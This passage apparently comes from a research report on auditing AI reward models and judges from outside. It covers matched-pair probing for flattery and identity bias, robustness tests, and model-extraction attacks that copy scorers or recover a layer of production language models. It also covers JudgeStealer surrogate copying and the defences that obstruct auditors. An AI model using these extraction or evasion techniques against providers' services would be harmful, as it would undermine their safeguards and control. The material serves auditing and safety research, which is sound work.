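A fixed set of scored answers may contain no two that differ only in flattery, in which case the auditor has to estimate the effect of flattery from answers that also differ in many other ways. With query access, the auditor can instead take an answer, change only how flattering it is, submit both versions and compare the scores.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two inputs that differ in only one respect. To test whether a scorer rewards length, an auditor adds sentences that contribute no information. To test for tone, the auditor rewrites a hesitant answer as a confident one without changing the facts. Replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" tests how the scorer treats a named group, and opening with "What a brilliant question" tests whether it rewards flattery. If the scorer always gives the same text the same score, the change must have caused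 any difference in score, whereas regression on released scores can't establish the cause.

Changing only one thing at a time is hard. Adding a flattering sentence also makes the answer longer, so the auditor needs a third version with a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place. Swapping the name of one group for another can make a sentence odd or call up a stereotype, so auditors average over many sentences and use several words for each group.

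To interpret a change in score, an auditor needs to know how widely the model's scores vary. Christian and colleagues gave ten open reward models the same prompt and compared their scores for the same short answers. One model's scores averaged −30.4 with a standard deviation of about 3.5, and another's averaged 0.03 with a standard deviation of at most about 0.03. If the flattering sentence added 0.4 to the score, the gain would be trivial in the first model and enormous in the second.

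Auditors can get round this by comparing one effect with another, as with a surrogate's weights. If a factual error inserted into the same answers lowers the score by 2.0 on average, the flattering sentence's gain of 0.4 offsets a fifth of an error, whatever the scale. If the auditor knows that the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that gain also means that the flattering version has a 60% chance of being preferred to the version without the sentence.

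Sometimes the auditor wants to change the prompt, for instance to see whether a scorer favours answers that agree with the user. Since scores are comparable only within a prompt, the auditor compares gaps instead. Let the user support rent control in prompt x₁ and oppose it in prompt x₂, and let answer a argue for rent control and answer b against it. The effect of the user's opinion is then

[r(x₁, a) − r(x₁, b)] − [r(x₂, a) − r(x₂, b)]

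If the first gap is 1.2 and the second is −0.3, the result is 1.5, and the scorer favours agreement. If the user's opinion had no effect on the scores, the result would be 0.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Matched pairs can only test suspicions the auditor already has. To find preferences that nobody had thought to look for, Christian and colleagues had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the units from which a language model builds text, including words, word fragments, emoji and bits of code. The models based on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens, and those based on Meta's Llama 3 family have about 128,000. Nine of the models came from the top twenty on RewardBench in January 2025, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters.

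Two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama, scored words very differently. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also rated "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's lowest scores went mostly to fragments of code.

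Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. More than 12,000 users had made 1.8 million comparisons among about 7,500 items. Christian and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users, so two models put roughly 78% of pairs in the same order, while a model and the users agreed on about 65%. Five models scored "Unconditional love" highest, and another scored "Sports bra" highest.

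The wording of the question mattered too. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever instead of the best, many tokens scored poorly on both questions and a few evasive ones, such as "depends", scored well on both, so the rankings did not simply reverse. For the best thing, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply between degrees of positive feeling than between degrees of negative feeling. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but only five models showed the reversal individually. Developers usually ask people which answer is better, and Christian and colleagues suspect that this leaves reward models less able to tell bad answers apart, but they did not test that explanation.

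Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. The link was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of this. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, the link was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The evidence for a general bias towards common words is therefore much weaker for the two positive questions.

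The most worrying results concern identity groups. "Blacks" and "homosexuals" were among the lowest-scoring answers to the question about the greatest thing. A search for short answers with very low scores found "Jews" for both the greatest-thing and the worst-thing questions. If the model had learned that the group was bad, the word should have scored well as an answer about the worst thing. Low scores on both questions suggest that the model learned to penalise any mention of the group. Christian and colleagues think this happened because such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers of the training data.

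A comparison with human rankings supports the same conclusion. EloEverything's users ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the average rank across the models was about 6,600th. The users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not. The models also disagreed with the users about innocuous items, ranking "Universe" around 320th when the users ranked it first, but that gap is much smaller than the one for "Black people".

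### Cheaper searches and longer answers

Anyone with a model's weights can run 256,000 queries, one for each token in a Gemma vocabulary, without asking permission. A service queried over the internet may limit the rate. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) lists limits of 1 to 25 queries per second for five commercial hate speech detection services. At one query per second, testing the whole vocabulary on a single prompt would take about three days.

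Testing a list of chosen words takes far fewer queries. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used 263 words that psychologists had linked either to personal achievement or to relationships with others. It tested them with 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

| Probe of one scorer | Queries | Time at one query per second |
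|---|---|---|
| Every token in a Gemma vocabulary, one prompt | about 256,000 | 3 days |
| Every token in a Llama 3 vocabulary, one prompt | about 128,000 | 1.5 days |
| 263 words, 54 prompts | 14,202 | 4 hours |

The shorter search still found a consistent difference. In positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. In negative prompts the difference reversed, so a general tendency to score certain words higher can't explain it. The effect was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations), and the paper traces it to the language models the reward models were built on. But a word list only covers what its compilers put in it, so this search would have missed the code fragments and the slurs at the bottom of the full rankings.

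One-word answers are also a weak guide to how a reward model scores the long answers that chatbots write. Developers train reward models mostly on full answers, so a single word is unlike almost all of their training data. A reward model scores the whole answer at once rather than adding up scores for separate words. "Black people" may score badly as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, yet make no difference to the score of an answer about the history of jazz. Most tokens are also answers that no chatbot would give, and training rewards or penalises only the answers that the chatbot writes.

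Christian and colleagues also tried longer answers in their first study, using an algorithm that swaps tokens one at a time to raise or lower the score. The results resembled the single-token ones, with words of love at the top and code at the bottom, which the 2026 paper calls preliminary evidence that the findings generalise. But the high-scoring strings were often ungrammatical. One began "Ultimate answer & undervalued" and ended "Cheers friend!". The algorithm also needs the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the score. An auditor who can only submit queries doesn't have these, but can use one-word answers to find suspicious words and then test those words in full-length matched pairs.

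### Reward Auditor

Designed queries can also check whether a scorer keeps to a correct judgment when something irrelevant changes. *Reward Auditor*, a paper accepted at ICML 2026, turns this into a statistical test. The test starts with pairs in which one answer is known to be better and calculates the scorer's confidence, meaning the probability that the better answer wins under the Bradley–Terry formula. The auditor then changes every pair in the same way and recalculates the confidence. If the gap between two answers' scores shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5, the scorer still picks the better answer, so its accuracy is unchanged, but its confidence drops from 0.82 to 0.62.

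Five of the ten types of change affect the prompt: quotation marks for emphasis, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, and typing errors. The other five rewrite the answers by replacing words with synonyms, expanding the text, adding headings and lists, translating the text, or both translating and restructuring it.

For each type, the effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops, which largely removes the problem of arbitrary scales. An effect size of 0.5 means the average drop is half the typical variation from pair to pair.

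A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the drop. If the change had no systematic effect, confidence would be as likely to rise as to fall in any given pair. The software therefore flips the signs of the drops at random, many times over, and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. With B rounds of flipping and k such results, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

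If 4 out of 999 rounds match or exceed the real result, p is 0.005. If the tests were independent, testing ten changes at the usual 5% level would give a faultless model up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The method therefore adjusts its thresholds to limit the expected share of false alarms among the weaknesses it reports. A scorer fails only if the drop is statistically significant and larger than a margin the auditor chose beforehand.

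*Reward Auditor* applied the test to 26 models. According to the paper's text, 21 failed on changes to both prompts and answers, but the detailed results for chat questions show significant drops for both kinds of change in only 15. Another seven had significant drops only when the answers changed, and four had none. The models were much more robust on maths and code than on chat and safety.

Translating the answers reduced confidence for 22 of the 26 models, and synonyms did so for 20. These drops are partly defensible. A scorer's preference could reasonably weaken when the question is in English and both answers are in another language, and a badly chosen synonym can make a good answer worse. The web link is a fairer test because it leaves both answers unchanged, and it still reduced confidence for 13 models.

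Expanding both answers reduced confidence in only four of the 26 models. The other 22 models' scores may still depend on length, because the test lengthens both answers together. To find a preference for length, the auditor has to compare a long version of an answer with a short one.

The paper also tested whether these weaknesses affect training. It trained two policies against each of ten reward models, five with low measured risk and five with high. One policy was trained normally and the other with similar changes added to the prompts and answers. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers. The second policy tended to do worse against the first when the reward model had higher measured risk, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This is encouraging for the method, but ten reward models is a small sample, and choosing them from the two ends of the range tends to exaggerate a correlation.

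### reWordBench

Accuracy can also fall sharply when the wording changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 changes to the questions and answers in RewardBench and tested ten of its leading reward models. Like *Reward Auditor*, it altered both answers in a pair. An answer surrounded by stray quotation marks may deserve a lower score, but if both answers have them, the better one should still score higher.

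Wu and colleagues noticed that in RewardBench's maths questions, every correct solution put its final answer in a box and every incorrect one put it under the heading "Answer". When they swapped the two formats, the accuracy of reward models that had scored above 95% fell to as low as 73%. These models had evidently relied partly on the box. For Python questions, one test added the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct program and "# good" to each line of the wrong one, which doesn't change what either program does.

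Seven of the ten models were conventional ones that give each answer a numerical score. The one that was most accurate on the original questions no longer ranked first among the seven after 18 of the 28 changes, so a model's leaderboard position is a poor predictor of how it will rank on slightly different text. Some changes barely affected accuracy but shifted the scores a lot.

Wu and colleagues also trained two reward models of their own, one in the ordinary way and one with a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. Altering RewardBench's harder chat questions cut the ordinary model's accuracy from 70.6% to 54.1%, close to guessing. The model trained with the penalty did worse on the original questions (66.4%) but better on the altered ones (57.7%), which suggests that some of the ordinary model's lead came from superficial cues.

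Both methods need only scores, so an auditor could use them on a closed model that accepted queries. An outsider can't use a scoring service to run tests that require access to the model's internal activity. For example, *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trains small classifiers on a reward model's internal activity to see whether it represents qualities such as harmfulness or verbosity.

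### Closed scorers that accept queries

No leading company lets outsiders query the reward model behind its current chatbot. The closest substitutes at the end of 2026 are moderation services, which score text for harmful content:

- **OpenAI's moderation model.** It is free, with a limit on the rate of queries, and returns a score for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The technical reference, OpenAI's *Moderations*, lets users request a dated version, so an auditor can avoid switching models halfway through a study.
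- **Perspective API.** This service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, scores comments for toxicity. It closes on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* set February as the last month for new access requests. An auditor without existing access is already too late.
- **Hosted reward models.** Anyone who signs up gets 100,000 free calls to NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, according to its model card. That would cover the 263-word search seven times but less than half of a Gemma vocabulary. The weights are public, so this is a convenience for auditors who lack the hardware.

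Hartmann and colleagues ran the largest matched-pair audit of such services. Between March and August 2024 they sent about 5 million queries to Perspective and to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In one experiment they swapped words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones, such as "gay" with "straight". They used 25,738 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts.

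Words for most marginalised groups raised the hate-speech score. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ people and appeared in every service. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word "gay" added 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label. But words for Latinx people often scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service seemed the least biased, though the model tested was the predecessor of its current one.

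Naming a group affected scores more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. A hateful sentence already scores near the top of the scale, so a group's name can't raise its score much. An auditor who tested only hateful sentences could miss most of the bias.

Hartmann and colleagues also found a likely cause. In their sample from HateXplain, a public dataset of posts, 85% of the sentences with neutral words for these groups were labeled as hate speech. A model trained on such data can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of hate. Christian and colleagues give much the same explanation for the low scores in reward models.

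Matched pairs test only the words the auditor swaps. Hartmann and colleagues expected the swaps to have a large effect on Google's service because it had wrongly flagged so much harmless text about Muslims, but they found none. They suspect that related words, such as "Islam", caused the errors.

The services also missed a lot of hate speech that contained no slurs or group names. On one dataset of such text, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful examples and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. Yet a randomly chosen hateful example had an 83% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The cut-off discarded this useful information, which is a good reason for auditors to ask for scores as well as flags.

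### What carries over to a private reward

An outsider can learn little from this about what a company rewards in training. A moderation service estimates whether text is harmful, which is only one of the qualities a reward model may score. The 0.24 for "gay" doesn't show that Google or OpenAI penalises chatbot answers that mention gay people, since the reward model may be a different system trained on different data.

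Results from open reward models don't transfer directly to closed ones either. Models trained on the same data by the same developer differed in how they ranked answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and four of the 26 models in *Reward Auditor* had no significant weakness on chat questions. These studies still give an auditor tested methods and a list of biases to look for first.

Even direct access to a private reward model wouldn't show what the company adds to the score afterwards, such as Nvidia's bonus for short answers. The effect of a bias also depends on what the policy writes. Under group relative policy optimisation, a reward for compliments has almost no effect if every answer in a group opens with one, but it makes compliments more common if only two of sixteen do. So an auditor who has measured the bias also needs to know how often the policy produced such answers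 during training, which queries to the scorer can't reveal.

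## Copying a scorer by querying it

An auditor with query access can also choose some inputs, collect the reward model's scores for them, and train a surrogate to give the same scores. Computer-security researchers call this model extraction and mostly study it as theft, in which a customer copies the model behind a paid service.

A surrogate is useful even to someone who can query the original. It runs on the auditor's own computer, so further queries cost almost nothing. It also provides gradients, which scoring services don't. Christian and colleagues needed gradients to search for high-scoring phrases. An auditor could search the surrogate for suspicious preferences, then check them on the original with a few queries.

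### What earlier attacks recovered

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models from services run by Amazon and by BigML, a machine-learning company. These services trained simple models for customers and returned a confidence value with each prediction. The researchers attacked only models in their own accounts.

Their simplest attack was on logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Anyone who sees the probability can convert it back into the total, which gives an equation whose only unknowns are the weights and the constant. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them all if the queries are independent, meaning that none repeats information the others contain.

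Tramèr and colleagues copied a model on Amazon's service that recognised handwritten digits, using 650 queries, 70 seconds and 7 cents. They copied a BigML decision tree trained on credit records with 1,150 queries. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested. They also tested the obvious defence of returning only the predicted category, which raised the average number of queries needed to copy simple two-category models from 41 to about 2,050.

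*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes several aims a copier might have. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the original's answer, right or wrong. A functionally equivalent copy matches the original on every possible input. Even such a copy may have different weights, because in a common type of network, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out doesn't change any output.

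The paper found that training alone doesn't produce a functionally equivalent copy. In one experiment, copies of a clothing-image classifier agreed with it on about 93.4% of ordinary test images but only 60.2% of images made of random noise. Randomness in training, such as in the starting weights, makes two networks differ even when they learn from the same data.

For networks with a single hidden layer, Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights directly. As the input moves along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off. The change in rate at that point reveals the neuron's weights. Copying a network with 100,000 parameters took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed with the original on 2 of 10,000 test images. The method needs very precise outputs and does not work on deeper networks.

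Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer of commercial language models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A language model first computes a list of hidden numbers, 1,024 of them in OpenAI's old model ada. Its last layer multiplies this list by a matrix to give a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the lists of scores can vary in only 1,024 independent directions. An attacker who collects somewhat more than 1,024 lists of scores can count those directions to learn the size of the hidden list. The attacker can also recover the matrix from the same data, up to a linear transformation that the outputs don't determine.

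Recovering this matrix cost less than $20 for ada and for another OpenAI model, babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Carlini and colleagues recovered only the size of the hidden list, and estimated that recovering the matrix would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. The attack combined log-probabilities with "logit bias", a setting that lets users make chosen tokens more likely. After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

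### Why reward models are a special case

A conventional reward model is usually a language model whose last layer gives one number instead of a score for every token in the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues' method fails on such a model because it works only when the output has more numbers than the hidden state, and a single score varies along only one dimension, whatever the model's size.

In another respect the single number makes things easier. The earlier layers turn the prompt and answer into a list of features, φ(x, y), and the last layer, or scoring head, combines them:

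r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + b

The smallest of Meta's original LLaMA models has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. If a reward model uses these as its features, its head has 4,096 weights and one constant. An auditor who knew the features and saw exact scores could work out all of them from 4,097 independent queries, which would take a little over an hour at one query per second.

For example, suppose a head has two features, and answers with features (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 2) score 1.9, 2.2 and 2.3. The first and third answers differ only in the first feature, by 1, and their scores differ by 0.4, so w₁ is 0.4. The remaining equations then give 0.5 for both w₂ and b.

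But the auditor knows the features only if the developer took a public language model, left its earlier layers unchanged and trained only the head. Developers normally train the earlier layers too, which changes the features and leaves the auditor with billions of unknowns. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) reports that solving equations takes one to four queries per parameter, for simple models whose structure the attacker knows. Even with one query per parameter, a reward model with 8 billion parameters would take about 250 years at one query per second. There is also no known reason to think the equations would be solvable. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last layer.

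An auditor who uses the wrong features may not notice, because 4,097 independent equations with 4,097 unknowns have an exact solution whether or not the features are right. The surrogate then reproduces every score the auditor collected, and the mistake appears only when the auditor tests the surrogate on new answers.

Rounding can make the copy inaccurate. If a service rounds the three scores in the example to whole numbers, they all become 2, and solving for the head gives two zero weights, so the copy scores every answer 2. Collecting more scores than there are unknowns helps because the rounding errors partly cancel out. Light rounding may do no harm. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding confidence values to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack, while rounding to two or three weakened it.

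Some scorers return only which of two answers they prefer. Doubling every weight in the head would leave all those choices unchanged, so an auditor can recover at most the ratios between weights. Each choice also carries much less information than an exact score. If an auditor needed 50 times as many queries, as Tramèr and colleagues did without confidence values, a head with 4,096 features would take about 200,000 queries. That estimate is probably too low for text, because their method changes one feature in small steps until the prediction flips, whereas changing a word in an answer alters many features at once.

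Generative reward models don't fit this scheme because they output their scores as text. For these, and for conventional reward models with unknown features, an auditor has to train an approximate surrogate on examples.

### JudgeStealer

*JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an extraction method designed for judges and reward models. They tried it on four models prompted to judge answers (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and a large Qwen model) and on UniRRM, a dedicated reward model with 8 billion parameters. UniRRM's weights are public, but the method used only its outputs.

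The questions came from two public datasets, Alpaca and GPT4All. For each question, the researchers collected answers from three language models drawn at random from 25. The prompted judges scored each answer with a whole number from 1 to 10, while UniRRM scored from 1 to 5 and could give fractions.

With GPT-5.4 as the original, the method had a budget of 600 queries, enough to score three answers to each of 200 questions. It chose the first 80 questions at random and the rest in batches of 20, using the surrogate as trained so far. For each candidate question, the software added up three measures:

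- how much the question and its answers differ in content from those already chosen
- how unsure the surrogate is about the scores
- how strongly the surrogate reacts to things that shouldn't matter, namely meaningless introductory text that makes an answer longer, and the order in which it sees two answers

Uncertainty counted a quarter as much as either of the other measures. The software also excluded the tenth of the candidates that least resembled any others. This avoids using queries on outliers, but an auditor may want to keep them, since a scorer's strangest judgments could well be on unusual answers.

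To measure bias, the software adds meaningless text to answers and checks how the surrogate's scores change, but it sends the original scorer only the unaltered answers. The method therefore doesn't directly test whether the original rewards padding. That would require the original to score each answer with and without the added text.

After each batch, the surrogate learned to predict the new scores. JudgeStealer spreads a little of the target probability over neighbouring scores, so that when the judge gave 7, predicting 6 is penalised less than predicting 1. Ordinary training would penalise both equally. At the initial setting, a score of 7 becomes a target of about 94% for 7 and 2.4% each for 6 and 8, with most of the remainder on 5 and 9. The software adjusts the amount of spreading as training continues.

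Once the queries are used up, the software turns the scores into comparisons. Three answers scored 8, 6 and 5, for example, give a complete ranking and three preference pairs (8 over 6, 8 over 5 and 6 over 5) without further queries, so 600 scores taken in threes yield 600 pairs. The surrogate trains on the pairs, then on the rankings, and finally on all the data together. Without the last stage, the surrogate lost some of what it had learned about scores, and the share of GPT-5.4's scores that it matched exactly on Alpaca fell from 38% to 27%. The complete procedure took 66 minutes on a machine with Nvidia H200 chips.

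For a conventional reward model, the answer with the higher score is the preferred one, so converting scores into pairs preserves its preferences. A prompted judge may rank two answers differently when it scores them separately than when it compares them directly. On average, the order of the judges' separate scores matched their direct comparisons 88.7% of the time, so about one in nine of the derived pairs may differ from the judge's direct comparison.

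The table gives results on Alpaca. Agreement on pairs is the share of direct comparisons in which the surrogate's verdict matched the original's.

| Original | Surrogate | Agreement on pairs | Exact scores matched | Mean error in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRRM (scores 1 to 5) | Llama 3.2, 1B | 76.6% | not measured | 0.86 |
| UniRRM (scores 1 to 5) | Qwen3, 1.7B | 83.6% | not measured | 0.64 |
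| GPT-5.4 (scores 1 to 10) | Llama 3.2, 1B | 73.6% | 30.8% | 2.39 |
| GPT-5.4 (scores 1 to 10) | Qwen3, 1.7B | 77.1% | 38.3% | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.4 (scores 1 to 10) | Qwen3, 4B | 87.8% | 43.4% | 1.40 |
| GPT-5.4 (scores 1 to 10) | Qwen3, 32B | 90.4% | 49.8% | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (scores 1 to 10) | Qwen3, 1.7B | 85.0% | 50.0% | 1.85 |

These are good results for so few queries, especially as GPT-5.4 could also declare a tie. But even the better UniRRM surrogate disagreed with the original on about one pair in six. Its mean error of 0.64 is large compared with many of the effects an auditor looks for. If a flattering sentence adds 0.4 to UniRRM's score, the surrogate could easily show no gain, or twice the gain. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct a surrogate that generally scores flattery lower than UniRRM does.

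Increasing the surrogate's size from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters raised its agreement with GPT-5.4 by more than ten percentage points, while a further increase to 32 billion added less than three. An auditor with enough compute should therefore avoid the smallest models. Exact scores were harder to copy than preferences, and even the largest surrogate missed half of them.

JudgeStealer's method of choosing questions improved agreement only modestly. When Sun and colleagues chose questions at random but kept everything else the same, agreement with GPT-5.4 on pairs fell from 77.1% to 75.8% on Alpaca, and from 78.3% to 74.0% on GPT4All. They also tested plain copying, which spreads randomly chosen queries over scores, pairs and rankings. It reached only 56.3% agreement with GPT-5.4 on Alpaca. With the same surrogate, plain copying came within three points of JudgeStealer for the Qwen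 and DeepSeek judges, and outperformed it for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 78.9% against 76.2%.

An auditor who only needs preferences might do better to ask for them directly. When Sun and colleagues spent all 600 queries on comparisons, the surrogate's agreement with GPT-5.4 on pairs rose to 83.2% on Alpaca but fell to 75.3% on GPT4All. This surrogate was almost useless for predicting scores.

Written reasoning may also help the surrogate. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 explained its reasoning before each score, and the 1.7B surrogate trained on both the explanations and the scores. Its agreement with GPT-5.4 on pairs reached 87.7% on Alpaca. Part of the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 scoring more predictably when it reasons first, since agreement also rose to 85.2% when the surrogate trained on the scores alone. The result is still encouraging for auditors of generative reward models, provided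 the company releases the reasoning along with the scores.

None of the copied models is a private reward model. The researchers told GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and creativity, so the surrogates show how these chatbots judge when asked to. DeepSeek V4 Pro is closer to a scorer used in training, because DeepSeek trained its V4 models to judge as well as to answer. But DeepSeek used its own rubrics in that training, and the model is open, so anyone can run it without building a surrogate.

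### A good judge or a faithful copy

A thief who copies a reward model wants to use the copy, perhaps to train a rival chatbot, and benefits if it lacks a flaw in the original, such as a preference for flattering answers. An auditor needs the copy to reproduce such flaws, because the audit is meant to find them.

Suppose a closed scorer gets 90 of 100 pairs right and prefers a flattering wrong answer in the other 10. A surrogate that gets all 100 right agrees with the scorer on 90. A second surrogate that reproduces the scorer's 10 mistakes and makes 10 others also agrees with it on 90, although it is right on only 80. Only the second, less accurate surrogate would help an auditor find the scorer's preference for flattery.

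The example also shows why overall agreement is a weak measure of fidelity for this purpose. Most pairs in a general dataset have an answer that nearly any competent judge would prefer, so a surrogate can score well on them without learning anything specific to the original. As with a judge that follows a rubric, only agreement beyond the untrained model's is evidence of copying. The auditor should also check agreement separately on the kinds of answers the audit is about.

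Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance, in which an attacker studies a copy to find weaknesses in the original. An auditor's technical needs are much closer to reconnaissance. Both the auditor and the attacker doing reconnaissance need the copy to reproduce the original's mistakes, because a mistake found in the copy matters only if the original makes it too.

This affects which queries to send, because random text may contain hardly any examples of the behaviour in question. In *MeaeQ*, Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) sent random sentences to an online hate speech detector and found that one category could outnumber the other by up to 30 to 1. In a test on a classifier they had trained themselves, a surrogate trained on 191 random Wikipedia sentences agreed with the original only 45% of the time, presumably because the surrogate had learned to give every sentence the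 same label.

They then used a language model to pick out sentences that looked like hate speech, grouped similar ones and sent one sentence from each group. With the same number of queries, agreement rose to 76%, and with 574 queries it reached 81%. An auditor could adapt this method to a reward model by selecting prompts and answers that involve flattery, refusals or political opinions, while including enough ordinary ones to learn the scorer's general behaviour.

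More complicated ways of choosing queries don't always give better results. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, trained small language models to imitate the answers of larger ones. Choosing prompts on which the two disagreed did not consistently work better than drawing prompts at random from each of several categories. Together with Sun and colleagues' results, this suggests that auditors should first decide which categories matter and cover each well.

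Auditors can also use one output to choose the next query. One method compared in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) copies a chatbot's text using 1,000 queries. It starts with three questions, generates 498 more from templates, and uses the remaining 499 to follow up on the chatbot's answers. To copy a scorer's judgments instead, an auditor could follow up a surprising score with a matched pair and add the new scores to the surrogate's training data.

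### What defences cost honest auditors

Some of the measures companies use to protect their models against copying also obstruct audits, apart from any ban on copying in the terms of use. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that providers may respond to copying with stricter access controls, heavier monitoring, altered outputs or higher prices, all of which also affect ordinary users.

Rounded or noisy scores mainly increase the number of queries an audit needs. If a service rounds to whole numbers, a gain of 0.4 from adding a flattering sentence changes the returned score in only about four matched pairs out of ten. If the service adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, the auditor needs about 200 matched pairs to measure that gain with a standard error of 0.1, even if the true gain is the same in every pair. Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs.

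If a service gives log-probabilities for only the most likely words, an auditor of the policy can use logit bias to add the rival word that Chlenski and colleagues' method needs to the list. One defence that Carlini and colleagues propose, stopping users from combining logit bias with log-probabilities, would also prevent this kind of audit.

Monitoring is especially a problem for audits that use matched pairs. Some detection systems that Sun and colleagues describe look for many highly similar or systematically constructed queries. An auditor who submits thousands of answers, each in two almost identical versions, produces that pattern. Unless the company exempts auditors, its system could block the queries that best show what causes a score to change.

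## Inferring the reward from a trained model's outputs

Outsiders who can't get scores from a company's reward model can still study the chatbot it helped to train. Training made some answers more likely and others less likely, so an auditor who can compare the chatbot with the model before that training can try to infer the reward that would explain the change, called the implicit reward. It covers everything the company rewarded, including length adjustments and automatic checks, so it may not match the scores of any single reward model.

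### The reward as a log-ratio

The calculation starts from the textbook training objective, which is the average score minus β times the drift penalty. For a single prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y|x) × [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

where the sum runs over every possible answer y. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on earlier work showing that one ideal policy achieves the maximum:

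π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

To find the ideal policy, take the baseline's probability for each answer and multiply it by exp(reward/β). Then divide by Z(x), the total of all these products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective shows why no policy does better than π*. The baseline cancels, leaving β log Z(x) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π*. Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*.

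Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when an auditor subtracts one answer's reward from another's. The difference between the two rewards is β times the difference between the two answers' log-ratios.

Suppose answers A and B both had a probability of 0.20 under the baseline:

| | Baseline | Policy | Log-ratio |
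|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Answer B | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.69 |

The log-ratios differ by 1.79. If β is 0.1, A's reward is 0.18 higher than B's, and if β is 0.5, it is 0.90 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A has a 54% chance of being preferred in the first case and 71% in the second. An auditor who doesn't know β can still tell which answer has the higher reward and compare reward gaps between pairs. If another pair's log-ratios differ by 3.58, its reward gap is twice as large, whatever β is.

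The baseline matters far more. If it had given A a probability of 0.75 and B a probability of 0.05, the log-ratios would be −0.22 and 0.69, and B would have the higher reward, by 0.09 or 0.46 depending on β. The policy is the same with either baseline and gives A six times as often as B, so an auditor who sees only the policy can't tell which answer the company rewarded more.

The formula is exact only for a policy that has reached the maximum. Training stops after a limited number of steps, so a policy may have moved only part of the way there, and further on some prompts than on others. The calculation also needs log-probabilities for complete answers, which most closed models don't provide, so researchers have developed methods that use only the text.

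### Maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning, widely used in robotics and control, looks for a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied it to two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained both models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward.

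The recovered reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the untrained model's internal representation of a text. The software adjusts the weights until non-toxic text from the policy scores higher than toxic text from the baseline by a set margin. It penalises a pair especially heavily if the toxic text scores higher.

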